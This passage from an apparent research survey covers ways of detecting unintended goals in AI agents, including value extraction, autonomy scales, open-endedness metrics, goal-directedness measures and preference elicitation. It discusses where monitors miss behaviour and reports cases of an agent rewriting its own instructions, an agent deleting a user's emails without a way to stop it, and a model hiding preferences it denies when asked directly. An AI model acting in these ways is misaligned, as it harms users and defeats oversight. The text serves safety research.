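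Most current agents have no explicitly stored goal to inspect. The CoinRun agent's goal, for example, is not written down anywhere in its network. A language-model agent may write out a plan, but its later actions are not guaranteed to follow that plan the way the recipe program's search follows its stored goal.

### Collecting values instead of listing them

Where no such record exists, researchers can try to infer a model's standards from its output. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) collected the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations and sorted them afterwards. This method can find values that a test based on a preset list would miss because nobody thought to include them.

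The researchers began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on fact. The study defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and gave the values short labels. For example, if a user complained that a job did not match its description and the model suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers checked the labels and found that they fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

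Huang and colleagues identified 3,307 different values, which they grouped into 266 clusters and then into broader categories. The most common values were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%. Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Some of the uncommon values were ones the developers did not want. These were signs of possible jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety training, and the researchers passed them to the company's safety teams.

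This is encouraging for detecting unexpected goals, because nobody had to list the unwanted values first. But a jailbreak may reveal more about what the user wanted than about the model. To protect privacy, the method also discards features that occur in only one or a few conversations, so it could discard the only evidence of a very rare goal. And since a Claude model labelled the conversations of other Claude models, it might share their blind spots.

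The study also measured which values were unusually common in particular tasks. For value $i$ and task $j$, it compared the observed count $O_{ij}$ with the count $E_{ij}$ that would be expected if values and tasks were unrelated:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the overall shares of that value and that task. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for discussions of controversial historical events. This association is very strong statistically but unsurprising. The score would measure the designers' surprise only if $E_{ij}$ came from their own forecasts.

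Expressing a value is different from having a goal. Claude often repeated a user's values, answering "authenticity" with "authenticity", but it opposed others, answering "deception" with "honesty". The values it expressed also changed with the task, and "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice. A stable goal could explain all this variation, but we can't identify that goal from a list of value labels. "Transparency", for example, describes how an answer reads without specifying an outcome that the model would work towards.

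Such labels can still suggest experiments. A designer could set up cases where transparency conflicts with professionalism, predict which the system will favour, and see whether the same ranking holds in new situations. That would be closer to what Brown and Young did with coloured objects in mazes. Huang and colleagues observed conversations as they happened, so their study could not include such a test.

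### Whether agents have motives of their own

Some researchers argue that current agents have no motives that could produce an unexpected goal. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) accept that language-model agents can make things that are new, surprising and valuable, but argue that the agents lack intrinsic motivation, lasting learning from experience, and intentions. An agent acts only on external inputs, and although it can choose its next action, it cannot refuse to produce a response.

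Reinforcement learning has methods called "intrinsic motivation", such as extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Franceschelli and Musolesi call these a synthetic version, because the designers still decide what earns the reward. Authentic motivation would mean being interested in the task itself, or changing the task to make it more interesting. They warn that this could be dangerous, since an agent might prefer something useless or far from what people asked for, and might escape human control.

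In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about models such as GPT-4. Brainard argues that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to gain things like knowledge and understanding. Suppose two carpenters each build a beautiful doll's house, one by following a library book and the other by working it out along the way. Only the second is being creative, though a value score for the finished houses might not distinguish them. Brainard does not claim that machines could never be curious, and the models discussed are now old.

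In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that creativity should not require conscious intentions, which they agree generative AI appears to lack. They treat creativity as an ability to keep producing new and valuable things non-randomly, and they count both intentions and repeated success as good evidence of this ability. They also reject the idea that the relevant intentions belong to the programmers or users, since neither group can accurately predict what a large model will produce.

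Pearson and colleagues take no position on whether a system can have intentions without being conscious. A designer can leave such questions open too, as when taking the intentional stance. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though it had no intrinsic motivation in Franceschelli and Musolesi's authentic sense. An agent can get its task from a prompt and its goal from training, so the absence of inner motives is little reassurance. But if agents act only on external inputs, designers should concentrate on what they do during assigned tasks and worry less about what they do when idle.

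### Levels of goal formation

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to measure how far a system directs itself, both while someone is using it and while it is idle. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and covers seven areas, including memory, social behaviour and goal formation. A system at level 0 does nothing without direct input. The other levels of goal formation are:

| Level | What the system does |
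|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out only the immediate task in the prompt |
| 2 | Divides an assigned goal into steps, using templates |
| 3 | Adapts its subgoals to reach an assigned objective |
| 4 | Forms and pursues its own long-term objectives, independently of prompts |
| 5 | Defines its own core purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it |

To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything. If it stops, it was following triggers. A system that posts a quotation every hour is following a schedule, but one that wakes regularly on an internal clock can count as self-directed if what it does next depends on its internal state.

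Presgraves scored six systems on goal formation while working and while idle. Claude Code and Manus, which carry out tasks such as programming, scored 3 while working and 0 while idle. ChatGPT and Siri scored 2 while working and 0 while idle. Hermes, another task agent, scored 3 while working and 2 while idle. Only Airi, a companion program, reached 4 while idle.

These scores are weak evidence. Presgraves, the only rater, also developed Airi. The ratings of the other five systems rest mainly on documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026, while Airi's draw on about eleven months of use. Airi's 4 also depends on distinguishing a clock that wakes the program from one that dictates what it does. A rater who rejected this distinction would give it at most 2. Presgraves discloses all of this and says that the scale still has no strictly observable test for level 4 while a system is working.

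Even with perfect ratings, the levels would measure how independently a system forms goals, not whether anyone expected those goals. Airi's developer built it to act unprompted, so a high score would not surprise the developer. The CoinRun agent would fail the Idle-Gap Test because it does nothing unless someone starts the game. Level 5 comes closest to measuring whether a goal was unexpected, because it includes overriding an assigned task, but an agent can abandon its task without defining a purpose for itself.

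A rater who gives a level 3 rating also assumes they know which objective the agent is pursuing. In the training levels, the CoinRun agent dodged enemies, jumped gaps and reached the coin, so a rater could easily have concluded that it was adapting its behaviour to reach its assigned objective.

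## Measures from open-ended evolution

A rating of how an agent forms goals covers one stretch of observation, so the designer has to follow the agent for longer to find out which aims it keeps and which actions were passing accidents. Researchers in open-ended evolution have a similar problem. Mutation constantly produces new kinds of organism in their simulated worlds, but most soon die out, so a count of everything new would mostly count failures. The researchers have therefore developed measures for long sequences instead of single products, although *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field has not agreed on a standard measure.

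### Counting how long things last

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed a way to tell whether evolution is taking place in a system, based on the idea that a useful innovation stays in use. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, simplified the method to work on fossils as well as simulations.

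The researcher first decides what to count as a component. Bedau and colleagues used genotypes in their simulations and taxonomic families in the fossil record. Each component has a counter that goes up at every time step while the component exists. If $f_i(t)$ is 1 when component $i$ is present and 0 when it is not, its activity is

$$a_i(t) = \int_0^t f_i(s)\,ds$$

as long as the component still exists at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. Adding up all the counters gives the cumulative activity $A(t)$. Dividing this by the diversity $D(t)$, the number of components present, gives the mean activity.

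Suppose three genotypes are alive at step 100. One has existed from the start, another appeared at step 60 and the last at step 90. Their counters are 100, 40 and 10, so the cumulative activity is 150 and the mean is 50. A system with a very high mutation rate would have many more genotypes but low counters, because few would last.

Some components last through luck, so the method also needs a comparison run. In Evita, one of the simulations, short programs copy themselves on a grid, and those that copy faster tend to replace their neighbours. Bedau and colleagues recorded how often programs reproduced and mutated in a normal run. They then ran a neutral version at the same rates, in which chance alone decided which program reproduced. The neutral run shows how much persistence to expect without selection. After making such comparisons, they found that cumulative activity increased over time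 in the fossil record but not in the simulations.

A component that persists without growing keeps adding to its counter. To avoid this, some researchers use "non-neutral" activity, which counts only growth. If a component's share of the population rises from $p$ to $q$ in one step, its counter goes up by $(q-p)^2$. If the share falls or stays level, the counter does not change.

*Flow-Lenia* (2025) applies both versions to a simulated world of moving, competing patterns. Because of the squaring, a share that jumps from 20% to 50% in one step adds 0.09, but the same rise in three equal steps adds only 0.03. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) therefore warns that its values depend on how often the researchers took samples.

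### The MODES toolbox

Comparison runs are hard to set up in many systems because researchers have to find every point where selection acts and replace it with chance. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar et al., 2019) instead uses a persistence filter, which keeps a kind of organism only if it still has living descendants a set number of generations later.

In this made-up example, the checks are 50 generations apart, and the filter also looks 50 generations ahead:

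| Check | Kinds present | Kinds that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | A, E |
| 3 | A, B, E, G | A, B |

(B has died out by check 3, but a mutation has produced it again.)

MODES then takes four measurements of the kinds that pass:

- Change is the number that did not pass at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that have never passed before.
- Complexity is the complexity of the most complex one, for example the number of positions in its genome that affect its fitness.
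- Ecology is their diversity, measured as entropy. Two equally common kinds give 1 bit, and a single kind gives 0.

At check 2, E passes the filter for the first time, so change and novelty are both 1. At check 3, B returns, so change is 1 but novelty is 0. Without the filter, F and G would also have counted as new.

Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on Avida, a platform where self-copying programs evolve, and on NK landscapes, a simple mathematical model of interacting genes. The results agreed with what they already knew about both. They consider open-endedness a matter of degree, and designed the toolbox to compare systems rather than to certify some as open-ended.

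### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Activity counters and MODES both need a population. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or versions of a game-playing program. The definition depends on an observer who tries to predict later artefacts from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss, or prediction error, on artefact $T$ after the observer has seen the first $t$ artefacts.

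The system is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point will always find some later artefact harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more artefacts always improves the prediction of a given later one:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

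An open-ended system meets both conditions. In the following example, the losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability:

| Artefacts seen | Loss on artefact 4 | Loss on artefact 5 | Loss on artefact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Noise fails this test because every number in the table would be the same for an observer who already knows that the noisy television shows random frames, so neither condition would hold. If somebody kept switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, each change might bring something novel, but the system would not be learnable because the earlier channels would not help the observer predict the next one.

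Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended for expert players because it kept finding moves that they did not expect but could study to improve their own play. For an average player, programs of this kind eventually become too strange to learn from. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in them.

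Nobody can confirm either condition by watching a system for a limited time, because both cover all future artefacts. Hughes and colleagues therefore let a system count as open-ended up to a time horizon. They put that horizon at about one month of training for AdA, an agent that learned a wide range of tasks in a simulated 3D world before the novelty began to level off.

### From organisms to inferred goals

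These measures were made for organisms and artefacts. Applying them to an agent's goals, as follows, is a proposal and not an established method.

Suppose a monitor infers the agent's most likely goal after each run. How it could do this is a separate problem. Over 12 runs on different CoinRun levels, the inferred goal is the coin for four runs, a ladder for one, the coin for two more and then the wall for five. A filter that requires the same goal in three consecutive runs drops the ladder, which may have been an accident. It accepts the wall as a goal at run 10, two runs after the wall first appeared.

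The levels need to differ, because a goal should predict behaviour when circumstances change. If the monitor recorded the same level five times, an agent stuck in a corner would seem to have the persistent goal of reaching that corner. The filter would also pass subgoals, such as collecting a key that every level requires, so the designer would still need to test the agent with a useless key.

Whether to count persistence or growth depends on when the goal formed. The CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right before the coin was moved. Its goal would not become more common during the tests, so non-neutral activity would not detect it, while a simple counter would keep rising. Non-neutral activity is better suited to an agent that is still learning, in which one goal replacing another may be the first sign of trouble.

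A designer could apply the idea of the comparison run by testing a second agent as a baseline. An agent trained on random rewards could not play the game, so the designer should remove only the suspected training pressure. For CoinRun, the baseline could be trained in the same way but with the coins in random places. If the original agent ran past the coin to the wall in 90 of 100 tests and the baseline did so in 8, the coin's fixed position during training would probably have caused most of the difference.

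This comparison can also hide a goal. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first round of training survived a second round. If both agents had the same first round, both might run to the wall in 90 tests, and the difference between their scores would be zero, so the designer should look at the original score as well as the difference. The comparison also requires someone to suspect the right training pressure, and finding the cause of a goal does not show that its designers failed to expect it.

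The observer's losses may be the most useful part to borrow. The designer could keep one forecast of the agent's goal fixed from deployment and update another after every run. If the fixed forecast gave the wall goal a probability of 1%, each wall run has a surprisal of 6.6 bits under it. Once a few runs have raised the updated probability to 90%, another wall run has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits under the updated forecast. An agent that picks one of 100 destinations at random would also have a surprisal of 6.6 bits under the fixed forecast, but updating would not lower it. Surprisal that stays high under the fixed forecast but falls under the updated one therefore suggests a consistent goal that the designer did not expect.

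The forecasts must be about the agent's goals rather than its path. If the agent repeated the shortcut run, its path would also become easier to predict, so a forecast of its path would flag a new ability.

The full definition of open-endedness is much less useful here. An agent that always heads for the wall is not open-ended, because even an observer who never updates finds each run exactly as surprising as the last. A newer measure has the same limitation. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) scores a system by how often it enters different repeating patterns and how long it stays in them. If a system settles into one pattern, its score falls towards zero as it is observed for longer. An agent with one stable, unwanted goal would look uninteresting by either standard.

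### Trivial systems and borrowed yardsticks

Some dull systems pass tests of open-endedness. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses a simple evolving program that, according to its creator Arend Hintze, meets every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, call its diversity trivial because the different entities it keeps producing are statistically much the same.

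*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) gives an even simpler example, a program that lists every possible string of symbols in order. This program counts as open-ended under several common measures of complexity if complexity only has to keep reaching new highs. The paper proposes a stricter definition that excludes the program by also requiring that complexity not drop significantly. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes it because an observer who works out the rule can predict every later string.

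A monitor could create the same problem by describing goals too finely. If it recorded "reach the coin at (2,5)" and "reach the coin at (3,5)" as separate goals, an agent that always fetched the coin would seem to form a new goal on every level.

Activity statistics also have a loophole. Dolson and colleagues point out that one component that selection keeps unchanged can raise the mean activity indefinitely. Alastair Channon suggested using the median instead, which a single component can't keep raising. But the median will also keep rising if more than half of the components stay unchanged.

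López-Díaz and colleagues object that researchers choose the components arbitrarily and that a component can take on new functions without changing the count. Both points apply to goals, since an agent might first collect keys to open doors and later collect them for their own sake. Their claim that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida seems too strong, given the tests on NK landscapes. Lisa Soros also used an early version of the framework in Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, but measured complexity by counting elements in the creatures' control networks. The ideas therefore transfer, but comparing scores from different platforms is risky when each has its own components and measure of complexity.

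Even within one platform, a measurement can miss things. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) counted the instructions in a digital organism's genome that contributed to its fitness. To save time, they first disabled instructions that seemed to have no effect in a short simulation on a small grid. In 21 cases, the stripped-down version later proved significantly less fit than the original. Moreno and colleagues suspect that the first test was too small or too short for some instructions to matter. Short tests of an agent could miss a goal in the same way. Moreno and colleagues also found only a loose relationship between novelty, complexity and adaptation, so a high score for one doesn't reliably indicate a high score for the others.

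### Measuring a system that outgrows the measure

*On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2023) argues that any measure relies on a model of what the system does. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will then fail to capture what is new. *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (Stepney, 2021) applied a simple model of open-endedness to the model itself and expanded the concept in the process. Stepney and Hickinbotham advise researchers to study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness and to develop specific measures for the innovations they find, instead of relying on general ones.

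Packard and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of things they have specified in advance, so it is unclear how they could recognise a new kind. One study they review tried to avoid this limit by running a learning algorithm on a stream of patents. The algorithm identified new clusters of industries as they became large enough to detect, without a prior list. Researchers could similarly wait to sort an agent's goals until they have observed them, though such an algorithm could still find only patterns recorded in its data.

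Hughes and colleagues disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and argue that an external observer makes measurement possible. Once researchers have chosen an observer, which could be a person, a group or a language model, they can test how well it predicts the system and whether more experience improves its predictions. Hughes and colleagues accept that observers may reach different verdicts. They suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, but leave the question open.

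This reply addresses the worry about outgrown models less well than the worry that open-endedness is a matter of opinion. An observer can learn, so behaviour outside its current model may produce a large prediction error even if nobody has a name for that behaviour. But the error depends on which features the observer tries to predict. If a monitor predicts only where a CoinRun agent stops, its error will be low for an agent that still reaches the coin but has begun destroying every ladder on the way. A designer can use a general measure to detect that something needs attention, but will often need a new measure to find out what it is.

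### Predicting and overseeing open-ended AI

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI agents. They argue that because later artefacts keep getting harder to predict, unpredictability is built into such systems, and nobody can determine at the outset which future products will be safe. Many open-ended systems also have no fixed objective with which a designer could compare their behaviour.

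The argument holds for an observer who stops watching, but not necessarily for one who keeps up. In the table of losses above, where $\ell(t,T)=T-t+2$, someone who has seen only the first artefact has losses of 5, 6 and 7, while someone who has seen every earlier artefact always has a loss of 3. A system with $\ell(t,T)=2T-t$ would also be open-ended, but its loss would grow without limit even for the up-to-date observer. A designer who knows only that a system meets the definition therefore can't tell whether an up-to-date observer's loss will stay constant or keep growing.

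Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give a more general reason for pessimism. They prove that, under measures of complexity that count random strings as simple, any system that meets their stronger definition of open-ended evolution is undecidable. No single program can answer every question about such a system's future adapted states. The proof concerns idealised systems with infinitely many possible states, so it does not rule out useful forecasts of what a real agent will do next week.

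Sheth and colleagues also argue that a safety certificate can expire. They define the risk of a future artefact as the harm that an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time $t$:

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

Here $h$ is the harm and $M_t$ is the observer's model. Certification fails if one artefact's risk is below the permitted limit and a later artefact's risk is above it. But this formula uses the observer's knowledge at time $t$ to calculate both risks, so a careful observer could have calculated the later risk in advance. It is more dangerous if the later artefact also looked safe at time $t$ but turns out not to be. A designer can catch this only by repeating the assessment with new information.

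One of their examples shows how a certificate might expire in practice. OpenClaw, an AI agent, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. A program that compared the file with the previous day's version could have raised an alarm after the first night. Changes inside a neural network leave no such readable record.

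Repeated tests are harder to interpret when a system keeps adapting. Sheth and colleagues note that small differences can lead to larger ones, and that researchers may be unable to recreate the agent's earlier state and surroundings. This weakens the comparison with a baseline agent, because two agents could diverge even under the same training pressures. The designer would need to run several copies of each agent to see how much they differ by chance.

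Sheth and colleagues suggest that inexpensive monitors screen everything an agent produces and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors or people. The monitors should adapt as the agent changes, and limiting how much it can change at once could give people time to keep up. These proposals are untested research directions. Hughes and colleagues likewise want open-ended systems to bring unexpected and possibly important artefacts to people's attention. They add that a system stops being open-ended for people who can no longer understand what it produces, because they can no longer learn from it.

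Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their evidence is that OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that growth outpaced security in one case, but not that it always must.

Oversight also has to account for harm that happens only once. In another incident they describe, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation, and the user could not stop it remotely. A persistence filter that required three such runs before raising an alarm would have been too late. A monitor should respond to the first irreversible action, or block it until a person approves, and leave for later the question of whether a lasting goal was behind it.

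## Inferring a goal from behaviour and testing whether it is new

Once a monitor has stopped any immediate harm, the designer still needs to know whether a lasting goal lay behind the agent's actions. Novelty scores cannot answer this directly because they measure differences between runs, and the shortcut run looks nothing like an ordinary run even though the agent is pursuing the same coin in both. To tell whether a goal is new, the designer needs a description of it and a way to compare it with the goals they already had in mind. A recording contains only situations and actions, so the designer must first estimate the goal from these.

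The standard tool for inferring a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and learns a policy. Researchers mostly use it to teach machines what people want, but a designer can also apply it to an agent. As Armstrong and Mindermann recount, early algorithms looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that the agent chooses with some randomness, taking better actions more often. Bobu and colleagues built the same assumption about people into their robot. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and some disappears when the observer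 watches the agent in more environments.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the best-fitting goal, but even the best fit may be poor. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how good the fit is. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome a number. It then imagines a family of agents that all pursue $U$ with different amounts of skill. Each of them behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its own average utility ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). For a single decision, an imaginary agent with skill $\beta$ takes action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

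$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

The number $\beta$ works as it did for Bobu and colleagues' robot, with 0 meaning random choice. The MEG of a real policy $\pi$ is the improvement that the best-fitting member of this family makes over random prediction:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

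Here $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$, and the logarithms are natural ones.

MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each with probability one half. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse has $\beta = \log 2$ and also approaches the cheese 80% of the time. On average, it gives the real mouse's moves a log probability of

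$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A random guess would give a log probability of $\log\frac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its log probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model with a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could carry a minus sign in such cases. A detector should include the sign to distinguish an agent that reliably avoids coins from one that fetches them. The score also adds up over decisions, so an agent can score higher just because its task is longer.

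The same example works with a CoinRun agent in place of the mouse and the coin placed on the left or right at random. An agent that always goes right reaches the coin half the time, which is no better than chance, so its MEG is 0 for "reach the coin" and 0.69 for "go right". If the coin is always on the right, as it was in training, both goals score 0.69, and MEG can't distinguish them unless someone moves the coin.

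### When an unlisted goal fits better

The designer does not have to name every goal, because MEG can also search a broad class of them, such as all the utility functions that a small neural network can represent, and report the highest score it finds. One possible detector would raise an alarm whenever the intended goal scores low and some other goal in the class scores high, as would happen with the agent that always goes right. This pattern suggests that the agent is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

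The test can also flag an agent that does exactly what its designers asked. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and a wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and each time measured a policy optimal for the reward.

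| Number of goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four goal squares, the gap is 16.5 even though nothing is wrong with the agent, which heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the actual reward does, because fewer policies do well on the narrower goal. A gap alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent has an unintended goal.

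Random errors can also produce a gap. In another CliffWorld experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made a random move 10% of the time. Its MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal in the class. This is probably because MEG is based on a model in which agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are just as frequent beside the cliff as elsewhere. Those moves would be less surprising under a utility function with a smaller penalty for falling off the cliff.

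The first row of the table shows a different problem. The highest score found in the class is lower than the score for the actual reward. If the class contains that reward, or something very close to it, the search must have missed the best goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen with neural networks, so the class score is only a lower bound, and a detector could miss a goal it can represent.

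To interpret a gap, the designer has to look at what the better-fitting goal rewards and then test whether the agent has that goal. In the four-square version, the designer could block the nearest goal squares. An agent whose goal is to reach any of the four would go to one of the others, while an agent whose goal is to reach only the nearest ones might keep trying to reach them.

MEG also depends on which outcomes the designer measures. If they leave out what the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. If they include too much, the score becomes meaningless, because any agent that never varies its actions is perfectly goal-directed towards taking those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. A sensible designer would measure the text's effects, such as a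 changed file or a sent email.

Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate outcomes, its MEG for those outcomes is at least as high as its MEG for the target. An agent that must pass through one room to reach a coin will look at least as interested in the room as in the coin. This helps the designer, because an agent with a goal for next week will show signs of it tomorrow. But they still need tests like the one with the useless key to find out which outcomes the agent wants for their own sake.

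Finally, the designer cannot calculate MEG from recordings alone, because the method has to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. This is easy in a grid world but difficult for an agent that answers real customers' emails, unless the designer builds a good simulation of the customers.

### Measuring the distance between goals

Once the designer has an estimate of the agent's goal, they can test how new it is by measuring its distance from the nearest goal on a list they wrote before deployment. This applies the idea behind novelty search to goals instead of runs.

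If the goals are reward functions, researchers already have distances for them. Subtracting one reward from the other in every situation would not work, because two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still recommend the same behaviour. One might be ten times the other, for example. Or it might add small payments for getting closer to the coin and take them back when the agent moves away, which changes the rewards along the way but not the best policy. Adam Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, removes this second kind of difference and then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of rewards. The distance is

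$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. STARC, a later family of distances by Joar Skalse and colleagues, also standardises the rewards before comparing them. If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, an agent that optimises one is guaranteed not to do very badly by the other.

The distance between two goals depends on which situations are compared. Take a simplified CoinRun in which a run can end with the coin only, the wall only, both or neither. The coin goal gives these outcomes rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the wall goal gives them 0, 1, 1 and 0. If all four are equally common, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If the designer includes only runs that end with exactly one of the two, the distance is 1. In the training levels, the coin was beside the wall, so the agent got both or neither. The two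 goals then have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, so a designer who compares them over the training data could conclude that the wall goal is not new.

The designer can also average the distance over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, instead of committing to one estimate. In the earlier table of goals and skills, a single wall run raised the probability of the wall goal to 41%, and a second run would raise it to about 90%. Multiplying these by 0.71, the wall goal's distance from the coin goal, gives an expected distance of 0.29 after the first run and 0.64 after the second. Using only the most likely goal would give 0 after the first run and 0.71 after the second. The expected distance therefore gives an earlier warning, but any errors in the probabilities carry over into it.

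A goal can also be written as a short program that awards points. Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent games in a virtual room containing toys such as balls and blocks, and translated the games into a small programming language. A designer could compare two such programs by counting the parts they share. "Take the coin" and "take the coin without touching lava" differ by one condition, so they would count as similar. But a small edit, such as removing the word "without", can greatly change the goal, and programs that look different may reward the same behaviour, so it would be safer to also compare what the programs reward. The main advantage of these programs is that a person can read them, which is rarely true of a neural network's utility function.

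A large distance on any of these measures does not show that a goal was unexpected. If the designer gave a distant goal a 60% chance in advance, finding it is no great surprise. Judging whether a goal was unexpected therefore also requires the designer's recorded forecast.

### Inferring a language model's preferences from its choices

The best-known attempt to infer unplanned goals in language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. From the answers, they estimated an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$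 for every event. To compare events $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns $z$ into the probability that the model prefers $x$. A $z$ of 0 gives 50%, and a $z$ of 1 gives about 84%.

The larger models' answers were quite consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three preferences formed a cycle, with the model preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. The utilities also partly predicted the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

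Some of these preferences would surprise most designers. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

These exchange rates come from fitting a curve to each country's lives, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

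$$N = e^{(b_{\rm Japan}-b_{\rm US})/a}$$

The exchange rate is very sensitive to $a$, which measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of lives saved. Suppose the difference in $b$ is 0.23. The exchange rate is then about 1.3 American lives per Japanese life if $a$ is 1, and ten if $a$ is 0.1. So a rate of ten could come from either of two different faults, a strong preference between countries or a slight preference in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved.

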